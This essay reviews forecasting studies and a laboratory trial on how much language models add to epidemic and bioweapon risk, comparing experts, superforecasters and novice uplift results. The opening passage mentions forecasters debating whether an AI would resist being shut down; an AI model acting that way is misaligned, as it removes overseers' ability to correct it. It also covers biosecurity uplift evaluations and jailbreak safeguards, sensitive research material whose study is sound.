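None of these questions isolates the risk that people will deliberately use AI to do harm. The AI questions cover any catastrophe that AI causes, and Hadshar's summary of the teams' arguments is mostly about systems that act on their own. Participants debated whether an AI would resist being shut down, whether its goals would match human values and whether people would put it in charge of important systems. They mentioned biological and nuclear weapons mainly as things an AI might use against humanity. An AI expert's 3% is therefore mostly an estimate of the risk from AI systems acting on their own.

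The questions about engineered pathogens are closer to misuse, but they cover accidents as well as attacks, whether or not AI helped. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so few of them can have been thinking of today's language models.

The best questions for this comparison concern attacks with biological weapons by 2050, whether or not AI plays a part. Participants made separate predictions for attacks by states and by non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and lone individuals. For attacks that kill at least 1,000 people, the biorisk experts' medians were 2 by non-state actors and 1.4 by states, while superforecasters expected one of each. Both groups predicted more attacks than the historical rate would suggest.

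For attacks that kill at least 100,000 people, the experts instead gave lower forecasts than the superforecasters. The experts' median was zero for both kinds of attacker, while the superforecasters' medians were 0.038 for non-state actors and 0.15 for states. This is hard to reconcile with the 3% chance the experts gave that an engineered pathogen will kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that people may not have connected their overall estimates to their estimates of particular routes to disaster. Alternatively, the experts may have had other routes in mind, such as an AI that releases a pathogen itself. Laboratory accidents don't seem to explain the discrepancy, because the experts predicted slightly fewer escapes that kill at least 1,000 people than the superforecasters did (0.5 against 0.68).

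A simpler explanation may be the format of the question. Someone who thinks there is a 3% chance of a huge attack could naturally answer "zero" when asked how many there will be, since zero is by far the most likely number. An answer of 0.038 looks more like a probability converted into an expected number of events. If superforecasters made this conversion more often than experts, the reversal could come partly from how the two groups wrote their answers. The long-range questions also run to 2100, which allows another 50 years for a catastrophe to happen.

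The teams' arguments about attacks covered the steps from intent to harm. Some forecasters doubted that anyone would choose a weapon that is hard to aim when guns, poisons and nuclear weapons exist. Others replied that a state without nuclear weapons might want one as a deterrent, or that a group might want to kill as many people as possible. They also disagreed about how hard it is to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and how likely someone who had one would be to use it successfully. Most teams counted only attacks that had caused the number of deaths in question, so their base rate for most attack questions was zero. Other forecasters wanted to include failed attempts.

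Experts didn't always see more danger in questions about states either. They expected observers to suspect 10.5 countries of having active biological weapons programmes by 2050, while superforecasters expected 7, and the experts were more confident about Russia and North Korea. But the experts' median prediction was that 8.5% of an expert panel would think the United States had such a programme, while the superforecasters' was 30%.

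### Who were the experts?

Only 14 of the 80 experts were biorisk experts. Williams lists eight graduate students, four policy researchers, two medical doctors, a professor and two people in advisory roles, with some people in more than one category. Six specialised in health security, and the others worked on technology policy, disease forecasting, computational biology, synthetic biology or bioengineering. They were not mainly people who handle viruses so, like Righetti's reviewers, they can't be taken to represent practising virologists.

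The sample was smaller still for the questions about pathogen catastrophe and extinction. The organisers worried that discussing how to kill most of humanity might inspire someone to try it, so they moved those questions to private surveys before and after the tournament, where participants gave numbers without explanations. Seven biorisk experts and 73 superforecasters completed the final survey. The experts' median of 1% for extinction is essentially the fourth-highest of seven answers, and seven different experts could easily have produced a median several times higher or lower.

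The two groups disagreed more about the risk of extinction from an engineered pathogen in the second survey than in the first. The superforecasters' median estimate fell by about a factor of ten, and the experts' median rose slightly. Williams found the same changes among people who answered both surveys, so dropouts alone don't explain them.

The experts were also more likely than superforecasters to have attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement. About 42% of the experts had done so, compared with 9% of superforecasters, according to figures from the full report that readers quoted under the Institute's announcement. Effective altruists try to find the most useful ways to do good, and many of them consider human extinction one of the world's most important problems. Someone who chose a career in biosecurity because of that concern would probably give a high estimate of catastrophic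 risk even before learning any biology. The organisers expected their biorisk experts to be more worried about catastrophes than people at an ordinary health-security conference.

Dropout may have added to the problem. According to one commenter, 51% of experts and 19% of superforecasters left before the end. The commenter also guessed that the experts who joined such an unusual project were especially open to unorthodox ideas. But selection could also have lowered the experts' estimates, since Karger points out that the most worried experts may have been too busy trying to prevent disasters to spend dozens of hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't take part because they thought the experts were wrong, and their absence would tend to raise the superforecasters' estimates. Karger was less worried about bias among the experts, since their answers were close to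 those in earlier expert surveys. This is only mildly reassuring, because those surveys may have attracted the same sort of people.

Two of the results suggest that experts' higher estimates don't come only from knowledge of their own fields. The experts as a group gave a median of 6% for extinction from all causes, six times the superforecasters' median, even though the question covered dangers outside each expert's specialty. A nuclear specialist, for example, also had to consider viruses and AI. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Both results would make sense if people differ in how fragile they think the world is, whatever they know about a particular danger. Specialist knowledge could still raise their estimates further.

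### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. They covered AI, climate technology, nuclear weapons and bioweapons. Karger had correctly predicted in 2024 that experts would be ahead on some questions and superforecasters on others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports a small, statistically insignificant gap of 0.18 standard deviations between the most and least accurate groups of participants. Superforecasters scored almost the same as experts who answered questions in their own fields.

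The clearest difference was on AI. The table gives the average probability each group had assigned to the outcomes that later occurred. The first three rows are standard tests of AI systems, and the last is an annual contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians.

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
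| Score on QuALITY (understanding of long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. They probably also underestimated the cost of the largest AI training run by 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $35 million and the experts' was $65 million, and Karger, speaking before the end of that year, thought both would prove too low. Superforecasters rely heavily on past trends and comparable cases, which works badly when a field suddenly speeds up.

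However, the experts' advantage on AI may not come entirely from knowledge of AI. In climate technology, experts also predicted faster progress than superforecasters, but there it made them less accurate. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram, the superforecasters' was $4.50, and the actual cost was $7.50. The experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, and the actual figure was 0.01 million. A tendency to expect dramatic developments in one's own field would produce this pattern across the two fields. It would also raise specialists' estimates of catastrophe, whatever the actual risk.

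Both specialists and generalist forecasters did better than the public. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median tournament participant, which would put a typical member of the public at about the third percentile of participants. But the results show that specialists have no general advantage over outsiders who are good at forecasting.

Individual forecasters did no better than either of two very simple methods, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. This was partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that these medians were more accurate than predicting no change, but they were not more accurate than extending the trend.

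### Can these scores settle the argument about rare attacks?

The organisers checked whether the forecasters who were most accurate on the short-run questions gave higher or lower estimates of catastrophic risk than the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

In both groups, people who were better at predicting other participants' answers, as measured by reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of catastrophe. This seems at first to favour the less worried forecasters. AI experts' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, but among the five in the top fifth for reciprocal scoring it was 0.24%. Karger and colleagues also found that people strongly concerned about AI overestimated how concerned everyone else was about its long-range risks.

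People can predict others' opinions well without knowing whether those opinions are right. Hadshar notes that superforecasters earned higher reciprocal scores than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Superforecasters had an advantage in predicting each other because they are a fairly small community whose members have discussed forecasts together for years.

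When a rare event doesn't happen, its absence provides little evidence about whose forecast was better. The biorisk experts gave a median 1.22% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity by the end of 2030, and the superforecasters gave 0.25%. If 2030 ends without such an epidemic, someone who started out thinking the two figures equally likely to be right should raise their confidence in the superforecasters' figure from 50% to only about 50.2%. If the epidemic does happen, their confidence in the experts' figure should rise to about 83%.

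Accuracy about AI progress is relevant to misuse because that progress affects how soon an AI system might be able to help an attacker. The superforecasters' large errors in predicting AI test results are a good reason to distrust their forecasts of AI progress. But someone can correctly predict an AI system's mathematics score and still know nothing about the other factors that determine whether misuse causes a catastrophe.

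More of the forecasts can be checked after 2030. Experts gave a 9% chance, and superforecasters a 1% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then have affirmed that artificial general intelligence exists. Other questions concern nuclear weapons and international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

The forecasts of smaller attacks are a better test for misuse, though a slow one. The experts' medians add up to 3.4 biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050, and the superforecasters' add up to 2. If such attacks happen independently and at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none by 2050 is about 3% under the experts' total and 14% under the superforecasters'. Seeing none would favour the superforecasters by about four to one, but it would also suggest that both groups had been too pessimistic.

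## How much do biology and biosecurity experts think language models add to epidemic risk?

The 2022 tournament predated today's language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, so in early 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel how much they could add to the risk of an epidemic. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports that the median expert put the annual chance of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Superforecasters gave similar answers this time. Most people surveyed thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030, but a model had reached it by April 2025.

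### Who took part and what they forecast

The panel consisted of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. According to a summary of the study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, some of the experts ran or worked in highly ranked molecular biology laboratories, some belonged to a research consortium for engineering biology, and others had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity or worked at think tanks. More than three-quarters had a doctorate.

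Of the 46 experts, 27 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 11 in biosecurity only and 8 in laboratory biology only. The Institute's summary gives one median for all 46, so it doesn't show whether the laboratory biologists were more or less worried than the biosecurity specialists. Groups of 8 and 11 are too small for a reliable comparison anyway. With eight randomly chosen people, a 93% confidence interval for the median of the wider group runs from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest, and on questions like this one those two answers could easily differ by a factor of 100.

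Participants forecast the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028. They first gave a baseline forecast with no assumption about AI, then considered 13 scenarios in which AI systems achieved particular results, such as a high score on a test, in the first quarter of 2026. For two scenarios about influenza, they also judged how much safeguards would help.

| Assumption | Experts' median for 2028 | Roughly one year in |
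|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 0.3% | 333 |
| AI matches the best team of virologists on the troubleshooting test | 1.5% | 67 |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make live influenza virus | 1.25% | 80 |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and screening of DNA orders | 0.4% | 250 |

In the second and third rows, the experts' median was slightly lower for a world where half of non-experts can make live influenza virus than for one where an AI system has done well on a test, even though the first sounds much more dangerous. The experts may have taken the test result as a sign of broader abilities that would also help with worse viruses than influenza. Or the difference may be noise, since there were only 46 experts. The survey is better evidence that experts expect a severalfold increase in risk than that they consider one scenario worse than another.

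The 0.3% forecast may include accidents as well as misuse. In a later survey by the Institute, "human-caused" covered both deliberate releases and accidental ones from laboratories, and the 2025 participants may have understood the phrase in the same way.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on preventing pandemics, created the troubleshooting test, the Virology Capabilities Test. Its questions cover laboratory methods and what to do when an experiment goes wrong. Virologists wrote and reviewed them, and left out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the test has 279 questions, of which 172 include images. Human experts scored only 21.1% on the other 107, so the questions are hard even for people in the field.

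To meet the survey's threshold, an AI system had to match the best of five teams of virologists, which scored much higher than a typical expert.

Troubleshooting matters because a written protocol doesn't tell a beginner why an experiment has failed. Seth Donoughe, a SecureBio scientist and co-author of the study, told TIME that safety experts had long considered the difficulty of troubleshooting a significant obstacle for terrorist groups. But the test measures answers to questions, and somebody would still have to do the laboratory work. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), reviewing SecureBio's work in *2025 in Review*, call it an open question how scores on such tests translate into changes in real-world risk.

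### What does a fivefold rise mean?

The rise from 0.3% to 1.5% is fivefold, but even at 1.5% the experts thought there was a 98.5% chance that 2028 would pass without such an epidemic. Still, if every such epidemic killed exactly 100,000 people, the expected death toll would rise from 300 a year to 1,500, and larger epidemics would raise both figures. If the yearly risk stayed constant for a decade, the same increase would raise the chance of at least one such epidemic in that decade from about 3% to 14%.

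This increase is the difference between two expert opinions, one of them about a hypothetical situation, and not an observed change. The six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed Righetti's model considered a narrower set of attackers and different AI abilities. Their combined median rose sixfold, from 0.1% to 0.6% a year.

The 1.5% also reflects more than the harm that good troubleshooting advice would do. Suppose a biologist expects AI to match the virologists in 2032 and is then asked to assume that it does so in early 2026. She may raise her forecast because the AI's advice would help an attacker, but also because she concludes that AI is progressing much faster than she thought and that systems with other dangerous abilities will exist by 2028. The test measures only troubleshooting ability, so a developer could not expect to bring the risk back to 0.3% just by making its model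 worse at troubleshooting.

The experts were fairly optimistic about safeguards. In the scenario where half of non-experts could make influenza virus, their median estimate fell from 1.25% to 0.4% if two sets of measures were both in place, which removes about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. Under the first set, companies would have to keep the weights of the most advanced AI models (the numbers that make a model work) private, so that nobody could download a model and remove its restrictions. They would also have to protect these models against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around those restrictions. Under the second set, major economies would require makers of custom DNA and other genetic material to check both their customers and the sequences ordered.

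An AI developer can't do all of this alone, because governments would have to pass the screening laws and ban the release of advanced models' weights. The forecast also draws on several kinds of expertise. A molecular biologist who regularly orders DNA may have a good idea of how easily somebody could evade screening, but probably isn't an expert on how long a defence against jailbreaks will last.

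### Why did the generalists agree this time?

In 2022, biorisk experts' median estimate of the probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen was 100 times the superforecasters', but the gap was much narrower for much smaller disasters. The Institute's 2025 survey asked about disasters of that smaller kind and found similar results for the two groups.

In 2022, the superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about attacks that kill at least 100,000 people. Their medians for attacks by states and by non-state actors add up to about 0.19 attacks by 2050, or roughly 0.7% a year. That is more than twice the 0.3% baseline that experts gave in 2025, even though the 2022 question left out accidents. The comparison is rough, because adding medians is not strictly valid and an expected number of attacks is not quite a probability. But it suggests that the superforecasters did not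 have to become much more worried for the two groups to agree in 2025.

The short time horizon may also have helped the two groups agree. A forecast for 2028 depends much less than one for 2100 on technologies that nobody has invented yet. But experts and superforecasters sometimes give similar forecasts for more distant events too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median was 62% among AI experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Participants mostly had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind, so the survey isn't evidence about epidemics.

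The wording of the 2025 questions removed another source of disagreement. In the tournament, participants had to make their own assumptions about future technology and policy, which Williams lists as a limitation. In 2025 the Institute told participants what to assume about AI, so people who expected different rates of progress could still give the same conditional forecast.

Recruitment also changed. Many of the 2022 experts had links to effective altruism, whereas the 2025 panel included university biologists, who probably have more ordinary views about extinction. But the 2025 panel also included people from biosecurity think tanks and workshops on AI and biosecurity, so some of the selection problem remained.

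The size of the disaster is probably the most important of these reasons. In 2022 the same experts were close to the superforecasters on some questions and far from them on others, which recruitment alone can't explain. A better test would ask the 2025 panel about extinction. If the gap reappeared, that would show that the two groups agreed about moderately large epidemics but still disagreed about the worst ones.

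The similar medians in Righetti's survey are only weak further evidence that the two groups agree. The Institute recommended his five superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in its 2025 study, so they were not a new sample. Everyone also read a draft with his estimates before answering, which could have made their answers more similar. Even so, the superforecasters were not less worried on every question, since their median estimate of how many science graduates would attempt an attack was about three times Righetti's own.

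### A threshold that AI had already crossed

The panel was much worse at predicting AI progress. Participants gave their forecasts between December 2024 and February 2025, without knowing that SecureBio was already testing AI systems on the Virology Capabilities Test. When the Institute and SecureBio compared the systems with the teams of virologists, they found that OpenAI's o3 could match the best team. Most participants had expected this to happen after 2030, but it happened within months of their forecasts. They expected most of the other capabilities in the survey between 2030 and 2040, but by the time the study came out, AI had probably reached at least one more of them, strong performance on long written questions about creating biological threats.

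A virologist can know exactly why an experiment is difficult without knowing how quickly AI systems are getting better at helping with it. Both kinds of knowledge affect a forecast of AI misuse, but people gain them through different work. Superforecasters had no special advantage in judging the pace of AI either, and in the 2022 tournament they had underestimated its progress even more than the experts did.

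The two kinds of knowledge enter the forecast at different points:

*risk in 2028 = (chance that AI passes × risk if it passes) + (chance that it doesn't × risk if it doesn't)*

An expert might put the baseline risk at 0.3% and forecast 1.5% if AI passes the test by early 2026. These numbers are consistent only if she thinks the chance of a pass is 20% or less, because a 20% chance of a 1.5% risk already makes 0.3%. If she thinks the chance is 10%, the risk without a pass has to be about 0.17%. Her baseline therefore reflects her mistaken belief about the pace of AI, even if she is right about viruses. Once she learns that an AI system has passed, her forecasts imply a risk of 1.5%.

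TIME reasoned in much the same way when it reported that human-caused pandemics could be five times more likely than a year earlier. But people don't have to keep their conditional forecasts once the condition is met. An expert who learns that AI passed the test so early may decide that passing is a weaker sign of danger than she had assumed.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which appeared at about the time the survey began, made a reasonable case that access to information is only part of what an attack requires, because the attacker must also physically make and release a biological agent. It concluded that the public language models of the time did not meaningfully increase the risk compared with the internet alone. The test result does not address the physical work, but it makes it harder to believe that newer models offer little beyond a web search, since the questions are difficult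 even for virologists.

The Institute planned to survey the same experts again to see whether they had raised their forecasts. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, provides partial evidence from a separate survey. It reports forecasts that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists made in connection with a laboratory trial, some months after o3 had passed the test. The forecasts were again for 2028 but covered a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage.

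The median was still 0.3%. If these people knew about the test result and agreed with the earlier panel about what it would mean, their median should have been closer to 1.5%. Perhaps many hadn't heard of the result, expected AI companies' safeguards to work, or doubted that a test score was good evidence of what an attacker could do. They also disagreed widely, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter putting it at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high.

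## Who best predicted whether language models would help novices in the laboratory?

The 77 people who put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.3% also forecast the result of a laboratory trial that tested whether language models help novices. Superforecasters were the most accurate and virologists the least, with other biosecurity experts in between. Most forecasters expected AI to help novices more than it did, but the virologists' largest mistake was expecting novices to do well even without AI.

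### A trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit that measures how much AI helps people with biology, ran the trial between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes how 153 people had eight weeks of four-hour sessions to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Four in five were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' experience of the main kinds of laboratory work. The virus they tried to make can't reproduce on its own.

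The researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use the internet without AI and 77 to use it with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without the usual safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests), so the filters can't explain a disappointing result. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but almost no instructions. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

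Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting novices' success by about three-quarters to AI more than doubling it.

The trial was too small to reliably detect a modest benefit on such difficult tasks. Hong and colleagues' calculations imply that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a real increase in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12% due to AI. The trial is therefore much better evidence against a huge benefit than against a modest one.

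There were some signs of a modest benefit. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports success rates for each task, including a warm-up and an extension in addition to the three core tasks.

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Growing cells | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 18% | 16% |
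| Producing the virus | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The difference in growing cells was close to statistical significance (p = 0.059), and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was significant (80% against 63%). This suggests a real effect, but comparing several tasks in more than one way will sometimes produce a significant difference by chance.

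After seeing the data, the researchers also combined all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were more likely to reach 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked.

Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

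### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rate in each trial group. The table shows the median forecasts that Parry and colleagues report and the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed when they planned the trial.

| Who | Internet only | Internet and AI | Second ÷ first |
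|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Virologists and biosecurity experts together | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters | 8.2% | 16.2% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| The trial's planners | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The virologists' forecasts deserve less criticism because the planners also expected about 40% of the AI group to succeed, even after designing the tasks, consulting experts and running pilot tests. Hong and colleagues point out that forecasters also tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science experiments.

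The superforecasters were nearly right about novices without AI, but they expected three times as many successes in the AI group as occurred. They ranked first partly because everyone else predicted so badly.

### Two different mistakes

The virologists' median forecast for the AI group was 34.8 percentage points too high. Their forecast for people without AI was 23.4 points too high, which accounts for two-thirds of the error. The other 11.4 points arose because they expected AI to add 10 points, but the AI group did 1.4 points worse than the group without it.

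For superforecasters the proportions were reversed. Their median forecast for the AI group was 11 percentage points too high. Only 1.6 of those points came from overestimating how well people would do without AI, and the other 9.4 came from overestimating what AI would add. Measured in percentage points, the two groups of forecasters therefore overestimated the benefit of AI by similar amounts.

The virologists expected a proportionally smaller benefit from AI than the superforecasters did. If 1,000 novices tried the tasks, the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the number who succeed by a third, from 300 to 400, while the superforecasters' medians imply that it would nearly double, from 82 to 162. Someone who thinks that novices can already do the work has less reason to fear that a chatbot will enable them to do it.

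These ratios are only a rough guide to what people believed, because the ratio of two medians can differ from a typical person's own ratio. Suppose one virologist forecasts 10% without AI and 40% with it, another forecasts 30% and 35%, and a third forecasts 50% and 90%. The medians are 30% and 40%, which gives a ratio of 1.3, but the three people's own ratios are 4.0, 1.2 and 1.8. A high starting forecast also limits the ratio. A person who expects 30% to succeed without AI can't forecast more than a 3.3-fold improvement, because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

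Adding the biosecurity experts to the virologists raises the ratio to 2.0, the same as the superforecasters'. The low expected benefit from AI therefore reflects the medians of 17 virologists and may not be typical of people with biological expertise.

The trial also can't show which ratio was closer to the truth, because its confidence interval includes both 1.3 and 2.0. Hong and colleagues' statistical model gives a ratio of 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35) for completing the core tasks, which is almost exactly the virologists' figure. The virologists may have been right about how much AI raises the success rate proportionally, even though they were badly wrong about how many people would succeed.

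The success rates themselves are much less uncertain. Five of the 76 people without AI succeeded, which gives a standard 95% interval for the true rate of about 2% to 15%. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded, which gives an interval of about 1% to 13%. The superforecasters predicted 8% without AI, which is within the first interval, and 16% with AI, which is a little above the second. The virologists predicted 30% and 40%, far above both intervals.

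### Why 30% was too high

Only 12% of people without AI managed to produce the virus, the hardest of the three core tasks, so no more than 12% could have completed all three. For the virologists' prediction of 30% to be right, at least 30% would have had to succeed at each task, including producing the virus.

Some practitioners still argue that outsiders exaggerate how hard laboratory work is. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, by Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio, which created the Virology Capabilities Test. Tacit knowledge is know-how that is hard to write down, such as a feel for when cells look healthy. Jia and colleagues say that a novice can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They also say that the simplest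 route to misuse needs only basic skills.

The trial supports part of this. More than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the planners had expected, even though that task seemed to depend heavily on tacit knowledge. But the low scores on assembling DNA and producing the virus show that learning each basic technique is very different from completing a long series of tasks. The virologists may have found it hard to imagine working without a teacher. Eight weeks of half-days is also less time than students usually spend in a laboratory before anyone expects results, so a longer trial might have produced more successes.

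### How reliable is the ranking?

The differences between the groups of forecasters were not statistically significant, which usually requires a p-value below 0.05. Parry and colleagues compared the virologists with everyone else and got p-values of 0.065 for forecasts of the AI group's success rate and 0.179 for forecasts of the internet-only group's. When they compared superforecasters with the two kinds of expert combined, they got 0.239 and 0.727. But the tests compare averages, not medians, so a few very high forecasts could have greatly affected the results.

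They also tested the ranking with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the existing answers to see how much a result depends on who happened to take part. In more than 75% of the samples, superforecasters had the lowest medians, biosecurity experts came next and virologists had the highest. That order is therefore likely, but there is still a fair chance that different participants would have produced another one.

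Individual scores give somewhat stronger evidence that the virologists predicted less accurately than the other groups. Parry and colleagues ranked all the forecasters on 12 questions with known answers, and the top 15 were ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, there would be about a 1.5% chance that none of the 17 virologists would make the top 15. However, Parry and colleagues call this cut-off arbitrary, and a different one could give weaker evidence.

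These results all come from one trial. Someone who overestimated novices in general would probably do badly on many of the 12 questions for the same reason, so the questions aren't 12 independent tests of judgment. The virologists misjudged how untrained people would do in an unusual experiment, which is weak evidence of how well they would judge whether a trained colleague could make a particular virus.

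### How did the result change estimates of epidemic risk?

Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and re-estimated the outbreak risk for 2028. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

This is a small change for a result that surprised most of them. But the trial tested only one part of the chain from intent to harm, and only for novices. A forecaster who worried mainly about trained biologists or accidents had little reason to change their estimate when undergraduates failed to make a harmless virus.

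Forecasters who had predicted the trial well were only slightly less worried than the rest. The 15 most accurate had a median risk estimate of 0.18% before they saw the results and 0.10% afterwards. The gap between them and the rest is small compared with the disagreement among forecasters in general, so predicting the trial well doesn't seem to go with a very different view of the danger.

Parry and colleagues also asked people how their estimates would change if the trial were repeated with newer models and had a different result. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, against 5% of the internet-only group, the median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would rise to 1.3%. A fivefold improvement in novices' laboratory success would therefore only about double the estimated risk, whereas the earlier 2025 panel had expected a fivefold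 rise in risk if AI merely matched virologists on a written test. The panels had different members and judged slightly different events, but the contrast suggests that people may give test scores too much weight when they haven't seen results from a laboratory trial.

The forecasters agreed more closely in the second survey. Parry and colleagues attribute this both to the trial's results and to participants having seen one another's forecasts, so it isn't clear how much of the change was due to the results alone.

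### Why were computer-based tasks so different?

A study published in the same month as the trial found a much larger benefit. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, with AI or with the internet alone. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The share of correct answers was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, a ratio of roughly three and a half.

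On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so their score may understate their ability. Still, people who knew about scores like these understandably expected AI to help in the laboratory.

One exception was a long virology problem, on which people with AI scored 53% and people without it scored 58%. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the most important scientific paper on the subject, and they think this removed much of AI's advantage because participants no longer had to find the information. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this result is less reliable than the others.

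Novices in both studies seem to have used AI imperfectly. On one molecular biology test, AI models alone scored 49%, but novices using AI scored only 25%. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify a problem. But participants who uploaded more images or used AI more were no better at growing cells, so encouraging people to use it more might not have been enough.

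The two studies measured different abilities. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both, concludes that AI is removing intellectual obstacles faster than physical ones. It also describes a case that neither study covers, in which a novice plans an experiment with AI and trained staff or laboratory robots carry it out. The novice's lack of manual skill would then matter much less.

Other evidence shows the same difference between planning and doing. The UK government's AI Security Institute found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The smaller laboratory trials are inconclusive. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an eight-person Anthropic trial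 that found no evidence of uplift, and a ten-person pilot study in which the AI group tended to do better but the numbers were too small to prove anything.

### How far does a mid-2025 result still hold?

The trial's figure for people without AI should remain useful for some time, because novices and laboratories don't change much from year to year, but its figure for people with AI began to go out of date before the trial finished. Luca Righetti, who co-authored the trial, noted in reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that companies had launched four new leading models while the trial was running. He proposed running such trials about every six months. He also thought that a trial could underestimate what the models can do because novices are slow to learn to use AI.

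Later models have improved in ways that matter for these tasks. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reanalysed participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*. In the DNA assembly task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA before starting laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly, but many had ordered several pieces, including wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, and 12 of those succeeded.

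Many people therefore failed at a step that didn't require manual skill, partly because AI had given them bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and answer badly worded questions better. If all 60 people who ordered materials had chosen correctly, and had then succeeded as often as the 29 who did, about 25 of the 77 would have completed the task instead of 12. This is probably too optimistic, since the people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. But better advice could raise the success rate even if novices' manual skills stayed the same.

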